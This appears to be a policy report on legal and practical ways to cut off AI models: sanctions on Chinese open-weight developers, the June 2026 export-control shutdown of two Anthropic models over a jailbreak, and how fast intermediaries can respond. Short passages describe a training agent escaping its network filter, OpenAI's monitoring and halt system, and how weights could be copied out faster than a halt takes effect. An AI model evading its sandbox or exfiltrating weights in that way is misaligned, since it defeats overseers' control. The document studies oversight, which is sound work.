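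On the other side, most people download weights to get work done. A model writes new programs and answers new questions, which makes it more like a machine than a book or a compact disk. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but let the government restrict what the code did, which was to unlock copy-protected DVDs. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 export control order suggests that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology under the export rules. A government lawyer could use that to argue that weights are a tool, although a textbook can contain technology too.

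The closest sanctions ruling is *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania, sold Iranian companies software containing information about chemical processes, and a jury convicted him of violating IEEPA. He argued that the law's exemption for informational materials covered the software. The appeals court disagreed, relying on an OFAC regulation that protects only materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, because Amirnazmi had been offering to tailor and update his product for his customers.

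That regulation would help a hub that only leaves a finished model online. It would not protect an engineer who fine-tuned the model for a blocked laboratory, or a cloud company that helped the laboratory prepare its next version. The regulation may also be less secure than it was in 2011, when the court deferred to OFAC's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a judge today would have to decide independently what Congress meant.

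The exemption does not cover exports restricted by certain export controls, but it has no similar exclusion for imports. An American who downloads Qwen from China therefore has a better claim to the exemption than a hub that sends an American model to a blocked laboratory. The difference is narrower under BIS's current rules because export controls generally do not apply to software that its developer has already published, but BIS can change those rules.

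No court has ruled on whether weights are informational materials. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued over the June order, invoked the exemption for the Anthropic models, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Its lawsuit is an awkward test because the order came under export control law, which does not contain the exemption, and because Anthropic had never published the weights. The argument for protecting finished weights on a public page seems stronger, mainly because Congress wrote the exemption so broadly. A judge facing a real emergency might still decide that Congress meant it for works like books and films, not weights.

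### The threat to sanction Chinese developers

The question became more pressing on 21 July 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen American technology. He told Fox Business that if it found theft, "we have the ability to sanction them". SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) links the timing to Kimi K3, a model Moonshot had unveiled a few days earlier that matched the best American models.

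Bessent was referring to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his evidence, which was that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Such traces would suggest that a developer had trained on the output of American models, but they would not show how it got that output, since people post a lot of AI-written text online. Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026) reported that the government had still published no specific evidence three days after the threat.

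Nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models, arguing that doing so would make American companies less competitive. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry repeated their argument on 27 July, accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and promised to take all necessary measures in response. Moonshot released K3's weights the same day.

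Officials had also considered milder steps, such as procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings. One option was the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes listing a laboratory as effectively blocking Americans' access to its technology. That seems overstated, because the list restricts what people send to the laboratory and doesn't by itself stop anyone from downloading its models. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, and more than 100 other firms, but the administration had already held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

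The October sanctions over the Google trade secrets hit a Chinese AI start-up and its investors, but not the maker of any widely used model. By 18 November the government had still not punished the big Chinese developers. According to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the government was instead considering making American companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States.

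### What sanctions would require of American hosts

If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN List under IEEPA, Hugging Face would have to freeze any money it held for Moonshot and stop selling it services. It would probably also lock Moonshot's account, which would prevent new uploads.

Hugging Face would find it harder to decide whether to keep K3's download page up. It could argue that the exemption lets it leave the finished files up, much as GitHub keeps sanctioned users' public code available. But wrongly hiding the page would be less risky than wrongly leaving it up. Unless OFAC gave an answer with the listing, Hugging Face might well hide the page before finding out whether it had to, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash.

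A hub would have less reason to remove versions that other people had made. If a student in Ohio fine-tuned K3 and posted the result, the student would not be on the list, and Moonshot would have little or no interest in the student's page. Removing the page would probably be over-blocking. That could change if the licence gave Moonshot payments or control over later versions. K3's licence is a modified form of the permissive MIT licence, so a hub's lawyers would have to read the modifications.

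A cloud company that runs K3 for its own customers, without paying Moonshot or getting help from it, could make much the same argument. It would have to end any revenue-sharing deal or technical support contract with Moonshot. Companies that had K3 ready on its release day had presumably worked with Moonshot beforehand, and they could not do that for the next version. Their customers could keep using K3, but it would slowly fall behind rival models.

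The government could try to close this gap by using the Commerce Department's technology-transaction powers to ban the model itself. A cloud company could then easily remove K3 from the models it offers, but it would struggle to identify customers who had copied the files onto rented servers. Those powers also come from IEEPA, so the exemption would apply to this ban.

Bessent's accusation of theft suggests another possible basis, PAIPA, the statute behind the October listings. The government would first have to show that distillation counts as stealing trade secrets, and Moonshot could argue that answers an AI company sells to the public are not secret. Blocking under PAIPA also does not cover "the importation of goods", according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). Nobody has tested whether downloading a model counts as importing a good.

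Sanctioning Alibaba would be far more disruptive than sanctioning Moonshot. Alibaba's Qwen underlies more than 150,000 other models on Hugging Face alone, and Alibaba is also a large retailer and cloud provider with American customers and investors. OFAC could choose a narrower restriction than blocking, or issue a general licence covering weights that Alibaba had already published. That licence would spare American companies from working out which of their models descend from Qwen, but it would leave every existing copy in use.

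## What happened when the government cut off two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within about five hours, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The department acted under export control law (ECRA), not the emergency powers law (IEEPA), but this is still the closest test so far of how a company would carry out an emergency order against a widely used AI model.

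Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend software against hackers.

### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

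The first warning came from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

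On Friday morning, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross met other officials to decide what to do. Accounts of the next few hours conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon. The person said that Anthropic offered other senior staff in the meantime and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes.

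An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. The models were still up at 2:30 p.m., when that deadline would have passed. Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the jailbreak was too specific to be dangerous, but he did not persuade Bessent and Cairncross.

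The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

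Amodei realised that the letter would force him to take the models offline, and called Lutnick back that night. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick replied that this was the goal. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, posted a notice about withdrawing the models, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

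Some accounts, including *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing the government, say the 90 minutes or so were for complying with the order in the letter. This is probably a mistake, because Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the letter, and Anthropic describes the order as taking effect immediately. A 90-minute limit starting at 5:21 p.m. would have run out at 6:51 p.m., about three hours before the models went offline. Herrera and Nolan say the Commerce Department set the deadline, while NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* attributes it to White House officials.

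The order took effect immediately, so if answering a foreign user's request counts as an export, Anthropic was breaking the order for more than four and a half hours while it worked out what to do. Commerce does not appear to have sought a penalty for those hours, but it had not promised Anthropic that it wouldn't.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export controls, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter therefore covered a French student in Ohio and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices. It did not treat US citizens or permanent residents as foreign.

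Anthropic could not tell these groups apart. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but the French student might have an American internet address and an American card. To apply the order selectively, Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from each user before answering their next request, and Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

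Even that would not have been enough for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies had built the models into internal tools, customer services and agents that send requests by themselves. Anthropic knows which company holds the API key, but not which of its employees typed the question. An American bank with one Indian programmer could have caused a forbidden export that Anthropic could not detect.

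If the official's account of Lutnick's reply is right, the government wanted a complete shutdown. The official was anonymous, so this is uncertain, but it fits the government's earlier demand that Anthropic take both models down. Export control law gives Commerce power over exports and foreign persons, but no obvious power to stop an American from using an American model at home. By barring a group that Anthropic could not separate from its other customers, Commerce got a shutdown that it probably could not have ordered directly.

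Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). This data could help Anthropic sort its direct customers if the government issued a similar order. It would help less with the Indian programmer at the bank, unless the bank also checked its employees' citizenship and gave Anthropic the results.

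### How the cloud platforms withdrew the models

Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the three largest American cloud companies, so it had to end access there as well as on its own website. At 9:26 p.m., four hours and five minutes after the letter arrived, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, and that its other models were unaffected. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the notice, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same announcement that day.

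Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub offered Fable 5 in Copilot, its programming assistant. On 12 June, GitHub suspended the model in every version of Copilot, citing Anthropic's announcement, but left the older Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). Google had sold Fable 5 since its release (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*), and Microsoft sold it through its Foundry service. Neither company appears to have published what time it cut access.

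The cloud companies had an easier job than intermediaries usually have under sanctions. Each had to remove one product that it listed by name, much as Apple and Google had done with TikTok, and none had to work out who its customers were. They were also acting at the request of their supplier, Anthropic. Lutnick addressed his letter only to Anthropic, so the episode does not show how quickly Amazon or Google would have obeyed a government order that Anthropic opposed, or whether their lawyers would have agreed that they had to obey it.

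Companies further down the supply chain had to find out whether they depended on the model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for tools that called Fable 5 under another name or switched to it automatically when a different model failed. It also advised them to record when they cut access and which model they used instead. Many could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, so the shutdown did much less harm than it might have.

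### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI "czar", gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Sacks also complained that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

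Officials did not rely only on Amazon's opinion. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked the findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified to a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the government makes its own assessments of such risks.

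The administration was also concerned about China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. Albergotti reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its talks about the jailbreak.

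In a statement that day, Anthropic replied that Amazon had found something minor. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which is ordinary work for people who defend computer systems. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were few, simple and already known. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process.

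Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. But Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself, and the NSA has not published its findings. The tests also show only that the answers Amazon obtained were harmless. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably worry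 that someone else would obtain harmful ones. The tests also don't address the concern about China.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first responded that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Both sources could be describing the same calls, since Amodei was arguing that there was nothing serious to fix.

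### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter. BIS had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They are about the fastest tool BIS has, because they take effect without public notice or comment and, according to Kessler's testimony, without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

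Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

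The most serious objection is that using a model over the internet had not previously counted as an export. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners, and a user received only text. Mayer Brown notes that BIS's website still carried its earlier opinions that such use was not an export. The House of Representatives had also thought a new law was needed to cover remote access when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

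The government could reply that access to a model is nearly as good as having it. A foreign laboratory with access can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether this makes access an export, and compares a model with ordinary software. Giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Someone who only sends questions to Fable 5 receives its answers, which is less than a machine-readable copy.

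Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, could themselves be controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. That question is already part of the dispute over the jailbreak.

The order was also very broad for its stated purpose. The military-intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied the ban to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. A court might have accepted that Chinese agents could pose as Canadians, but the government would have had more trouble explaining why the ban covered foreign engineers at Anthropic who already worked on the model.

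Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that ECRA requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kessler later testified that is-informed letters don't need such a review, but this answers the question only if the military-intelligence regulation alone could justify the letter.

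Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". BIS may also have had doubts, since its November rule on remote access regulates chips and does not declare remote use an export.

### The lawsuit and the way back

No court ruled on the dispute. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but negotiated rather than sue. It had good commercial reasons to do so, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

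Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June the American company, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case after the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling that the next company to receive such a letter could rely on, and Commerce can make the same legal claim again.

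Negotiations began the weekend after the shutdown, when senior Anthropic engineers travelled to Washington. They held almost daily talks with officials about Fable 5's safeguards for the next two weeks. A US official told Axios that the government's AI testing centre (CAISI) and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed part of the service to return, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Otherwise, each organisation would have had to check every potential user's nationality, and many would probably have had the same problem as Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention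 Fable 5.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had promised to search for security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also wrongly blocks more harmless programming requests, which it passes to Opus 4.8.

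Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS the same day, and GitHub (2026) announced its return to Copilot. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry customers regained access soon afterwards. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

### What would have been different under IEEPA?

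IEEPA would have put the government in a stronger position on the export question, because it also covers services, as OFAC's ban on some cloud services to Russia shows. The government could have defended an IEEPA order restricting Fable 5 by arguing that the model was a service to foreigners, without having to argue about what "export" means.

The president would first have needed a declared emergency over a foreign threat. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the existing emergency over information technology, Executive Order 13873, is a poor fit because it concerns technology coming into the United States from foreign adversaries. Trump could have declared a new one, since he had already directed Lutnick to act. The threat would have had to be the foreign hackers or spies who might use Fable 5, because the flaw in its safeguards was an American problem.

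The essay argues that IEEPA is an even weaker legal basis than export control law, partly because IEEPA exempts informational materials. That may be too pessimistic, because OFAC's regulation protects only material that already exists, and a chatbot writes its answers on request. A judge who accepted this argument could have upheld a ban on the service, though judges in the TikTok cases quickly ruled against the government's restrictions.

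OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so acting through it would probably have required the government to publish an executive order, and perhaps an agency determination with the details. The government would have lost little by acting publicly in this case, because Axios reported the letter the same evening and Anthropic announced it to its customers. The main advantage of the letter was that it took less time to draft.

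A public order would have bound Amazon, Google and Microsoft directly, along with the banks that handled foreign customers' payments. Each company would have had to interpret the order on a Friday night and would have faced its own penalties for getting it wrong. That could have made it harder for Anthropic to hold out, but the companies' lawyers would also have disagreed about what the order meant.

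An IEEPA order could have been more precise. OFAC's service bans usually depend on a customer's location, not nationality. If Trump had banned Fable 5 for users in certain countries, Anthropic could have blocked most of them by internet address and billing details and let Americans keep using it. Some people in those countries would have got through with a VPN. Lutnick's restriction let nobody through, but it also cut off every lawful user in the United States.

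### Fast to switch off, slow to switch back on

| Event | Time after the letter arrived |
|---|---:|
| AWS posts its notice | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| Users lose access to Fable 5 | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Legion sues | 11 days |
| Commerce permits Mythos 5 for named organisations | 14 days |
| Commerce lifts the controls | 18 days |
| Fable 5 returns | 19 days |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the first four hours was spent on technical work. Some of the time went on understanding the letter, since Amodei had to call Lutnick about what it meant. The government had also taken most of a day to send the letter, and the shutdown came roughly a day, or a little more, after Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday. An informal request during that time achieved nothing, and Anthropic acted only when it had a written order with penalties attached.

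Officials had threatened the company with export controls weeks before, and the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. So Commerce had time to think about which law to use. An agency that had only just learned of a dangerous model might not have a letter ready by the next afternoon.

The order took both models offline but left the older Claude models running. It did not distinguish between users, so British hospitals lost Fable 5 along with any hackers who were using it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model.

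Almost everything about Anthropic made the order easy to enforce. It is an American company with a chief executive whom officials could telephone, and a conviction or a long fight with the government could have ruined its plans to sell shares. It had never published the weights of either model, so no customer had a copy to keep running. Its resellers were large American companies that did what it asked within hours. Although Anthropic thought the order was wrong, it obeyed the same evening.

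Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out six weeks later, has none of these features. Its developer is in Beijing and its weights are public, so a letter to Moonshot could not have shut off the copies other people were running.

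## Could intermediaries act fast enough in an AI crisis?

Intermediaries could probably cut off a dangerous model within a few hours if a cooperative American company ran it, and faster if that company had prepared. They might need days to find a foreign developer that rents servers through resellers, and they could not recall an open-weight model that people have already copied. Most of the delay comes from deciding to act and finding the target, since switching something off usually takes seconds or minutes.

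### The five steps of a response

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. Officials decide what to do and issue an order.
3. Companies find the accounts or machines concerned.
4. Companies cut them off.
5. Someone confirms that nothing continues elsewhere.

Intermediaries control the search and the cut-off. They share the job of spotting problems with officials, since an AI company or cloud provider may see one first, as Amazon did in June 2026.

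Model hubs and many cloud providers can suspend accounts under their own terms without waiting for a government order. But a company that acts before an order has to rely on those terms, because IEEPA's good-faith protection covers only people who act under the statute or an order.

No single intermediary can confirm that the danger is over, because each sees only its own customers. An agency would have to collect reports from all of them and look for the target at companies that had reported nothing.

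### How much can happen in the meantime

The time it takes to copy a model's weights indicates roughly how fast intermediaries would have to respond. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Slow disks can make it take longer, but data centres often have faster links.

Some automatic controls are much quicker than that. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for research jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, other models monitor the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If they detect a problem, they can raise an alert or send the job's ID directly to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks the job's permission and blocks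 the request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.

The table shows how much data could cross the same link during four different delays.

| Delay | Data copied |
|---|---:|
| 35 seconds, OpenAI's maximum for halting a research job | 44 gigabytes |
| 13 minutes 20 seconds | 1 terabyte |
| 2.5 hours, between an alert and a manual shutdown at OpenAI in September 2026 | 11 terabytes |
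| 4 hours 5 minutes, between the June 2026 export control letter and AWS's notice | 18 terabytes |

In the last of these periods, someone could have copied a model the size of Kimi K3 six times. Control Room would probably not interrupt the copying, because a file transfer already running needs no further output from the model. A company would also have to block outgoing network traffic to protect the weights.

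The 35 seconds also start only after a person or monitoring software has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's incident in September shows how long that can take inside a single company. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an AI agent in training had used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

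If a government issued an order to several companies, they would have to interpret it and identify customers, which nobody at OpenAI had to do during those two and a half hours.

### How the FBI recalls fraudulent wires

The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain is a quick way to ask banks to freeze stolen money. It mostly helps people who were tricked into wiring money to the wrong account. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* explains that victims should contact their bank immediately and file a complaint online. If the case meets the FBI's criteria, its Recovery Asset Team sends the transaction details to a designated contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.

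In 2025 the team handled 3,574 domestic incidents this way and froze $507 million of the $833 million involved, or 61%. Including international cases, it handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity blog. The difference between these totals implies that it froze about 53% of the money in international cases, so money that crossed a border was only somewhat less likely to be frozen.

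These percentages measure money, not response times, and they cover only the cases that the FBI took on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, a common form of wire fraud, with losses of $3.05 billion. Most of those victims cannot have had money frozen through the kill chain.

The FBI's examples show why a designated contact matters. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal who had impersonated their lawyers. The real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank, without success. When the FBI team asked for a freeze, the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

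Records of earlier cases can also save time. In March 2025 the team had an account frozen after a Missouri victim sent $1.3 million to it. The following month, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and questioned the payment, which let the Oregon bank recall the money. The account's owner was the victim of another scam. A cloud provider that finds a suspicious account in an AI emergency might also find that its owner had done nothing wrong.

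The FBI also tells victims to ask their bank for a "hold harmless" letter, a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall turns out to be a mistake, which gives that bank less reason to hesitate.

Wire recall works partly because money can be in only one place at a time, so a bank that freezes it soon enough leaves the criminal with nothing. A developer whose cloud account is frozen may still have a copy of the model elsewhere, so freezing the account just as quickly would achieve less.

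### How technology companies respond to attack footage

Attack footage is more like model weights because people can copy it. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people posted more than 12,000 copies of the video within 24 hours, according to the SPLC, an American civil rights group. Technology companies responded by setting up an emergency protocol through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry association.

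GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* describes the current version of the protocol. GIFCT's Operating Board, which includes member companies, can activate it when attackers' own footage is spreading online. Members then share "hashes", numerical fingerprints of the video and images. Other members can search for matches without receiving the original files or any user's data, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove what it finds.

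After the supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022, GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m. the same day, according to its *Incident Response* (2022). Members added about 870 distinct images and videos before the activation ended the next day. Amazon's streaming service Twitch had cut off the gunman's broadcast within two minutes, but copies on other sites still drew more than three million views, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT’s Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question*. The Counter Extremism Project, a critic of GIFCT, considers this a failure of coordination.

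GIFCT took much longer after the attack on a San Diego mosque on 18 May 2026. Police received the first call at 11:43 a.m. local time, according to 10News' *Teenage gunmen in San Diego mosque shooting shared live video of attack*. GIFCT activated the protocol more than 20 hours later, and members added about 110 items (GIFCT (2026)). The attackers had streamed the shooting on a private Signal call. A viewer showed it to someone else on Discord, who recorded it, and the recording later reached websites that specialise in gore, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. The protocol requires footage to be circulating, so during part of the delay there may have been little for members to find. Members were also exchanging information before the activation.

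GIFCT has no equivalent figure to compare with the FBI's success rate. The number of hashes measures how many versions people made, not how many copies members removed or missed.

The protocol depends on membership and on agreed criteria for activating it. Its members also get plenty of practice using it. GIFCT activated its incident response framework 14 times in 2025, the year Anthropic and GitHub joined (GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026)), and another 21 times by early October 2026. Companies responding to a rare AI emergency would have much less experience.

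### A model that a cooperative US company runs

Suppose officials learn that a popular model can help users build a dangerous weapon, and its American developer agrees to take it offline. The developer needs to know only which model to block. It can then refuse requests for that model on its own servers and ask its cloud partners to do the same.

The technical work could take minutes. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system than its research jobs and already have their own shutdown procedures, according to 凤凰网. In June 2026, users lost access to Anthropic's models less than five hours after the government's letter arrived, and the company spent some of that time working out what the letter meant. A company that had agreed with officials beforehand on the meaning of such a letter could perhaps cut off access within an hour.

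A large model may also run in many data centres so that it keeps working if one fails. Stan cites experts who doubt that a single switch would be enough to stop it, partly because the developer may not control every data centre. Each cloud partner would therefore need its own way to stop the model and confirm that it had stopped.

Emergency restrictions would not affect answers that users have already received from a model. If the model had written a program that attacks other computers, that program would keep running without the model. Someone who had stolen the model's weights could also keep using them elsewhere.

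### A foreign developer behind resellers

Suppose a blocked laboratory abroad is training a model on 2,000 American chips that it rents through a reseller with 300 other customers. The American cloud provider can act, but it sees only the reseller's account.

The provider could shut down the whole account within minutes, cutting off 300 customers who had done nothing wrong. It could instead ask the reseller which machines the laboratory was using, but that might take days, and the reseller might warn the laboratory. The laboratory could then copy a one-terabyte checkpoint in about 15 minutes over a link like the one above.

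A better approach would be for the provider to look for large groups of machines that had been running near full power for weeks. It could block their outgoing traffic before questioning the reseller. This might take a few hours and would affect far fewer customers, although a lawful customer with a large training run would also lose time.

The laboratory might also have accounts with other resellers. Its payments could lead investigators to those resellers, but a bank that sees only the first reseller's transactions would not know who the real customer was. Unless officials sent providers the account details they already had, the search could take weeks, as it did with Funnull's administrator.

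Any checkpoint that the laboratory had already copied would escape, as would its work in data centres that need nothing from American companies.

### An open-weight model that people have copied

If the dangerous model has open weights, a hub can take down its page within minutes, and cloud companies can stop offering it to customers. Both need the model's name and a way to recognise modified versions.

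Removing a model quickly reduces how many people get it, but a malicious user needs only one copy. Suppose people download a model 100,000 times on its first day, at a steady rate. If the hub hosting it removes the page after an hour instead of a day, it prevents about 96,000 downloads, but about 4,000 have already happened. A home computer with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download a 15-gigabyte model in 20 minutes, well within that hour.

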